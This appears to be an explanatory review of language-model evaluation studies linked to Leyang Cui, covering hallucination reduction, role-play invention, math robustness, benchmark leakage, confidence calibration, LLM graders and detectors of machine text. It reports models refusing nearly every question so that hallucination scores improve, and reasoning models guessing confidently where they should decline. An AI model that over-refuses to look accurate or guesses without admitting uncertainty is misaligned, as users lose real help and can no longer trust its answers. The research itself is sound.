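| Discard | 30.95 | 20.51 | 46.53 | 54.26 | 28.08 | 43.14 | 7.8 |
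| Refusal | 31.11 | 20.59 | 46.99 | 49.17 | 25.30 | 42.19 | 6.6 |

For this model, discarding the examples worked best overall. It improved on standard fine-tuning in all six tests and did not make the model less helpful. With the larger Llama 2 13B, refusal tuning gave the lowest hallucination rates on three of the four benchmarks that GPT-4 judged, but again reduced helpfulness. With Pythia 7B, a weaker model that failed the test on about 30% of all examples, open-book tuning raised the hallucination rate on LIMAEval from 57.97% to 65.53%.

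The main objection to the refusal tuning results is that the researchers left refused questions out of the hallucination rates, so a model could improve its score by answering very little. For example, Pythia's hallucination rate on TruthfulQA fell from 85.11% to 60%, but it refused 94.68% of the questions. Wan and colleagues had sampled only 100 questions, so the 60% is based on about five answers. Pythia's helpfulness on the same questions fell from 4.49 to 1.13.

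The researchers checked whether the refusal-tuned models refused the right questions. Models with standard fine-tuning had hallucinated considerably more on the questions that the refusal-tuned models declined than on the others. For the stronger models, this is good evidence that the refusals were well targeted. The refusal-tuned Llama 2 7B declined 36% of the TruthfulQA questions. The share of all questions, including refused ones, that received a false answer fell from about 64% to 31%, but helpfulness on that benchmark dropped from 6.93 to 4.95.

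Wan and colleagues support their explanation by pointing out that models which failed more of the tests also hallucinated more. This is weak evidence because Pythia was trained on much less text than the others and probably had other shortcomings. The discard results are more direct evidence because they come from removing the suspect examples. The published survey also cites a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, which found that models eventually learn new facts from fine-tuning but then hallucinate more. The explanation is therefore better supported than any one of the three methods for reducing hallucination.

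The survey makes two criticisms of training models to admit ignorance. Annotators who write "I don't know" cannot tell what the model knows, and the behavior carries over poorly to out-of-domain questions. KCA largely addresses the first criticism by testing the model itself, but the second still applies. Wan and colleagues name two further limitations: KCA depends on GPT-3.5, and it changes the data without making the training process less prone to produce hallucination.

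### When invention is the task

Both methods treat hallucination as a defect. In August 2025 Cui helped organise a half-day tutorial at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence that started from a different kind of task, in which a model plays a character. The conference programme (IJCAI, 2025) lists Cui third among eight organisers, who included Deng Cai and Shuming Shi.

The organisers argue that role-playing requires deliberate hallucination, because a character needs experiences and opinions that no source can confirm. Their aim, which they call "controlled hallucination", is for the model to invent freely within limits. Some limits are explicit, such as a description of the character, and others are implicit, such as what the character could know at the time. The conversation becomes rigid if the model invents too little, which the organisers call under-hallucination,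 but too much invention breaks the limits.

For example, a model playing a medieval knight should be able to describe a made-up ride from the day before. It should not mention a telephone, forget the name it gave its horse or ignore the user's statement that the knight is old. In the survey's terms, some fact-conflicting hallucination is acceptable in role-playing, but input-conflicting and context-conflicting hallucination are still errors.

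The survey's definition would still count the ride as a hallucination. Whether it is also a fault depends on what the user asked for, which neither ICD nor KCA takes into account. If a model tuned to refuse replied that it lacked the facts about yesterday's ride, the reply would be accurate but useless. The tutorial therefore covered ways to train models to stay within a character's limits and to change decoding so that it leaves room for invention.

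## What do the tests by Cui and colleagues show about the reliability of language models?

The evidence for ICD and KCA comes from benchmarks, and many of the KCA results depend on GPT-4 as a judge. Cui has also worked on several studies of how far such measurements can be trusted. Most of these studies date from 2023 to 2025 and tested models that newer ones have since outperformed.

### Does a correct answer survive a small change to the problem?

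GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school word problems on which GPT-4 scored over 90%. In *GSM-Plus*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested whether models still score this well when the problems are changed slightly. Cui is the second of five authors, and the first author, Qintong Li, was an intern at Tencent AI Lab.

In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. The researchers altered each of the 1,319 test problems in eight ways, producing 10,552 new ones.

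| Alteration | Example |
|---|---|
| New numbers | 16 eggs become 20, and $2 becomes $3 |
| Longer numbers | 16 eggs become 1,600 |
| Decimals or fractions | $2 becomes $2.50 |
| Extra step | Janet also uses two eggs for a hair mask |
| Reversal | Janet earns $18; what does each egg cost? |
| Rewording | The same facts in different words |
| Distraction | Janet gives her parrot two eggs, but a neighbour replaces them |
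| Missing fact | The problem no longer says how many eggs the ducks lay |

With the hair mask, Janet sells seven eggs and earns $14. When a fact is missing, the correct response is to say that the problem has no answer. GPT-4 drafted the alterations, and human annotators corrected 18.85% of them.

The main measure is the relative drop in accuracy:

drop = 1 − (accuracy on altered problems / accuracy on original problems)

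The results below include Abel 70B, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for mathematics. All figures are percentages.

| | Original | Altered | Drop | Drop without missing-fact problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.25 | 85.58 | 8.23 | 5.46 |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.62 | 61.19 | 16.88 | 14.18 |
| Abel 70B | 83.85 | 59.94 | 28.52 | 18.81 |
| Llama 2 70B | 56.71 | 40.04 | 29.40 | 19.38 |
| People | 96.77 | 98.75 | −2.05 | −0.91 |

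All 25 models did worse on the altered problems. GPT-4 solved about 87% of the variations on problems it had solved in their original form, compared with 70% for GPT-3.5 and 57% for Llama 2 70B. Abel outscored GPT-3.5 on the original problems but not on the altered ones, so fine-tuning for mathematics had raised its benchmark score more than its underlying ability.

The models performed well when the problems had new numbers or wording, which suggests that they had not simply memorised the answers. They performed worse with extra steps, reversals and distractions. In one reversed problem, a baker has 11 cups of flour, needs two cups per dozen cookies and bakes 36 today. GPT-4 correctly calculated that the remaining flour was enough for 2.5 dozen, but then treated half a dozen as impossible and answered 24 instead of 30.

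The models did worst on problems with missing facts. The published averages imply that GPT-4 handled about 68% of these problems correctly and Llama 2 70B almost none. In one problem, a ping-pong player scores "more points" in the second half of a game, but no number is given. ToRA-13B, a smaller model, treated this as twice as many points and calculated a total. This is a hallucination of the kind KCA is meant to prevent, except that the information is missing from the question rather than from the model's training.

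Li and colleagues argue that the altered problems are no harder, because people did just as well on them. However, the human scores come from only 50 original problems and their variations, and were too close to 100% to show a small increase in difficulty, such as the added chance of a mistake when a problem has an extra step.

The researchers also tried four ways of prompting a model: asking for step-by-step reasoning, showing it examples with many steps, having it split the problem into smaller ones, and having it write a program. None removed the gap. A fifth method, which alternates between setting a subgoal and calculating it, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on missing-fact problems from 40.83% to 54.17%. But it also raised accuracy on the original problems, so the overall gap hardly changed.

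AI has since moved far beyond school mathematics and into research. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports reliable arithmetic from step-by-step reasoning alone, even on variations of GSM8K problems. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) finds that rewording has little effect on stronger models, and that irrelevant context causes a collapse in performance only in GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The drops in the table therefore no longer show how the best models perform.

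Missing facts may be a more lasting problem. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), a Bangla version of the benchmark, tested six open models. The best scored 92.70% on the original problems, but none reached 34% when a necessary fact was missing. Bangla may have made the problems harder, and the study included no leading commercial models. Still, noticing that a problem has no solution is a different skill from solving hard problems, and most mathematics benchmarks don't test it.

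### Had the models seen the problems before?

A model may also do well because the test problems were in its training data. In *ThinkBench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined this with the AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. They compared results on 500 problems from 1983 to 2023, which had long been public, with results on the 30 problems from 2024. They also used 198 graduate-level science questions.

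For each problem, a language model wrote a version with a new setting and the same answer. For example, two unknown numbers became the growth rates of two plants. Three other versions added typing errors or irrelevant text. The score for the altered versions is:

½ × (lowest result on the three noisy versions + result on the new setting)

Across 16 models, accuracy fell by an average of 24.9% on the older AIME problems and 11.8% on those from 2024. The researchers concluded that the older problems had leaked into the training data. OpenAI's o1-preview also solved 74.2% of the older problems but only 50.0% of the 2024 ones, although human contestants' median scores were about the same on both sets.

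The scores on the unaltered problems are better evidence of leakage than the lowest of three results, which is also lowered by ordinary variation between attempts. A model that solves a problem four times out of five would solve three versions in a row only 51% of the time, even if the changes had no effect. This applies to old and new problems alike. The 2024 set is also so small that GPT-4o's relative drop of about 25% there corresponds to a single problem.

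*ThinkBench* lists Cui as the fifth of 12 authors. Both it and the next study discussed here give Cui's affiliation as Westlake University, so the Westlake entry on the hallucination survey's journal page seems less likely to be left over from an old account. Cui may have renewed the connection with Westlake in 2025.

### Does a model know when it is right?

Users could allow for a model's errors if it reported low confidence in its wrong answers. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), Zeng, Xuan and colleagues tested whether reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, do this better than ordinary chatbots. Cui is the third of four authors.

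The researchers asked each model to end its answer with a confidence score from 0% to 100%. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says 70%. To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (*n*<sub>g</sub> / *n*) × |accuracy<sub>g</sub> − confidence<sub>g</sub>|

Here *n*<sub>g</sub> is the number of answers in group *g* and *n* is the total. If a model's stated confidence is 90% for every answer and half the answers are right, its error is 0.4.

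The comparison covered ordinary chat models with general fine-tuning, models trained on examples of reasoning written by a stronger model, and models trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The last column below shows how many questions each model declined to answer on SimpleQA and FreshQA, two tests of factual knowledge.

| Model | Training | AIME accuracy | AIME calibration error | Questions declined |
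|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | General | 9.67% | 0.752 | 2,492 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning examples | 65.7% | 0.240 | 76 |
| Skywork-32B | Examples, then reinforcement | 51.3% | 0.183 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General | 23.0% | 0.570 | 480 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement | 68.0% | 0.136 | 81 |

Calibration improved at each stage of reasoning training, but apparently for different reasons. If the models were overconfident throughout, average confidence was about 85% for Qwen and about 90% for the model trained on reasoning examples. The second model was better calibrated mainly because its accuracy had risen more than its confidence. Skywork was less accurate than that model but still better calibrated, so its confidence must have fallen.

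The models' confidence scores also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On AIME, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one rose from 0.695 for Qwen to 0.813 after training on examples and 0.928 for Skywork. Calibration also improved on science questions, although the two smaller reinforcement-learning models were trained only on mathematics or programming. Zeng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning encourages models to reflect on their answers, but they did not test this explanation directly.

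The smaller reasoning models answered thousands of factual questions that Qwen had declined, and got nearly all of them wrong. On questions that only the reasoning models attempted, the 32B versions were right less than 4% of the time. They were no more accurate than Qwen on the questions that all of them attempted. Refusal tuning in KCA had the opposite effect, making models decline more questions.

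The researchers describe this as the model becoming less aware of the limits of its knowledge, and they link the loss to small models. DeepSeek-R1 also declined far fewer questions than DeepSeek-V3, but it was more accurate and better calibrated on the questions both attempted. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which OpenAI's o1 declined more questions than GPT-4o, so reasoning training does not always make a model decline fewer questions.

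One possible cause is a reward that depends only on the final answer. If a wrong answer is scored no lower than "I don't know", guessing never lowers a model's reward. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the models already declined fewer questions after training on examples, before they had any reinforcement learning of their own. They may have learned from the examples to always answer.

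A model's stated confidence also depends on how researchers ask for it. When they asked Qwen in a second message to assess its answer, its calibration error on AIME fell from 0.752 to 0.289. The same change raised DeepSeek-R1's error on SimpleQA from 0.324 to 0.551. A confidence score is therefore hard to interpret without testing the particular model, prompt and type of question.

### Can a model grade other models' work?

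Researchers often use language models as graders because human annotators are slow and expensive. In *Exploring the Reliability of Large Language Models as Customized Evaluators*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5 with human graders. Cui is the second of four authors on the paper, which appeared at a conference in January 2025.

The researchers first asked GPT-3.5 to propose criteria for grading tasks. For explanations written for five-year-olds, three experts approved 56.52% of its criteria and deleted 35.15%. For 252 varied everyday tasks, they approved only 16.19% and deleted 79.22%. Missing criteria were much rarer than deleted ones, but some mattered. When the task was to describe a type of film briefly, GPT-3.5 proposed creativity and left out conciseness.

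GPT-3.5 then graded individual texts. Its scores agreed more closely with human scores when it considered each criterion separately before giving an overall score. The correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, rose from 0.128 to 0.407 for the explanations. It was 0.282 for short stories and about zero for mathematics.

GPT-3.5 was better at judging general qualities of language, such as coherence and relevance, than creativity, the use of analogies and length. In mathematics, it marked every solution as logically sound and complete, including those with mistakes. Even when it identified a fault, its score could be too high. For example, it flagged "condensed" in an explanation of perfume as a word a five-year-old might not know, but still gave the text four out of five for simple language. A human grader lowered the score to three.

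The human scores are an imperfect standard. The average correlation between two people's scores was 0.40 for the explanations and 0.45 for the stories, so no grader could have agreed closely with all of them. On the everyday tasks, GPT-3.5's scores agreed with the human scores more than the human scores agreed with each other. Its failure in mathematics is more serious, because whether a calculation is correct doesn't depend on the grader's taste.

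The researchers also had people correct GPT-3.5's draft grades. Agreement between the human graders rose from 0.64 to 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the correlation with independent human scores in mathematics reached 0.669. Some of the extra agreement may come from everyone starting with the same draft.

GPT-4 behaved much like GPT-3.5 in a smaller test, which is a reason to be cautious about the KCA hallucination rates that GPT-4 produced. This similarity does not show that those rates are wrong, because checking a factual statement is a different task from checking a calculation. The results are also weak evidence about current models, which are far better at mathematics.

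### Can software recognise machine-written text?

Detectors of machine-written text often work well on one kind of writing from one model, but a teacher or editor rarely knows which model, if any, a writer used. *MAGE* (2023) therefore combines human texts from ten sources, including news, stories, reviews and scientific abstracts, with texts from 27 models. The benchmark has 447,674 samples, according to *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026). The ACL Anthology's author page, *Leyang Cui*, lists Cui third of nine authors on the version published in 2024.

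People did little better than chance at telling human texts from machine texts, with an average accuracy of 54.50% over the two kinds. The best detector was Longformer, a language model for long documents that the researchers fine-tuned for this task. The table shows the percentage of each kind of text that Longformer identified correctly.

| Test | Human texts | Machine texts |
|---|---|---|
| One source, one model | 97.30 | 95.91 |
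| All sources, all models | 82.80 | 98.27 |
| Unfamiliar models | 83.31 | 89.90 |
| Unfamiliar sources | 38.05 | 98.75 |
| Unfamiliar sources and GPT-4 | 52.50 | 99.14 |
| The same, with adjusted threshold | 88.78 | 84.12 |
| The same, after paraphrasing | 88.78 | 37.05 |

Longformer labelled almost 62% of human texts from unfamiliar sources as machine-written. One reason is that it relied partly on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Machine text tends to have lower perplexity, so Longformer often mislabelled predictable human writing.

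The researchers reduced these false accusations by using a few samples from the original sources to adjust the score at which the detector labels a text machine-written. The detector then caught 84.12% of GPT-4's texts from new sources, the figure given in the published abstract. It still wrongly flagged about 11% of human texts, which is far too many to justify accusing someone of cheating based on the detector alone.

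The detector failed on paraphrased texts even with the adjusted threshold. The 37.05% only partly measures evasion, because the researchers also paraphrased the human texts and counted the results as machine-written.

*Spotting AI's Touch* (2024), on which Cui was third of six authors, addresses this weakness by scoring each sentence for signs of paraphrasing. Its best detector, with false alarms limited to 1%, reached 69.27% accuracy on familiar kinds of paraphrase and 47.21% on new ones by GPT-4. Adding a version of this method as a first filter before the *MAGE* detector raised the share of paraphrased texts caught from 37.05% to 78.50%, with no increase in false alarms. But GPT-3.5 produced both the test paraphrases and many of the training examples, which gave the filter an advantage it would not have against an unfamiliar paraphraser.

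Detectors still make many errors on texts from unfamiliar sources. *MD-ProTector* (2026) reports results for detectors trained on the benchmark in two standard ways. On texts from unfamiliar models, their average accuracy across human and machine texts was 89.78% and 90.92%. On texts from unfamiliar sources, it was 67.99% and 75.11%, and the detectors misclassified 63% and 43% of human texts. The 67.99% average is almost the same as Longformer's 68.40% in the original study.

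*DeBERTa-ConPara* also describes the benchmark as especially hard when the detector's threshold is fixed in advance, as it usually has to be in practice. All these tests use text from models available in 2023, so they do not show how well detectors recognise text from current models.
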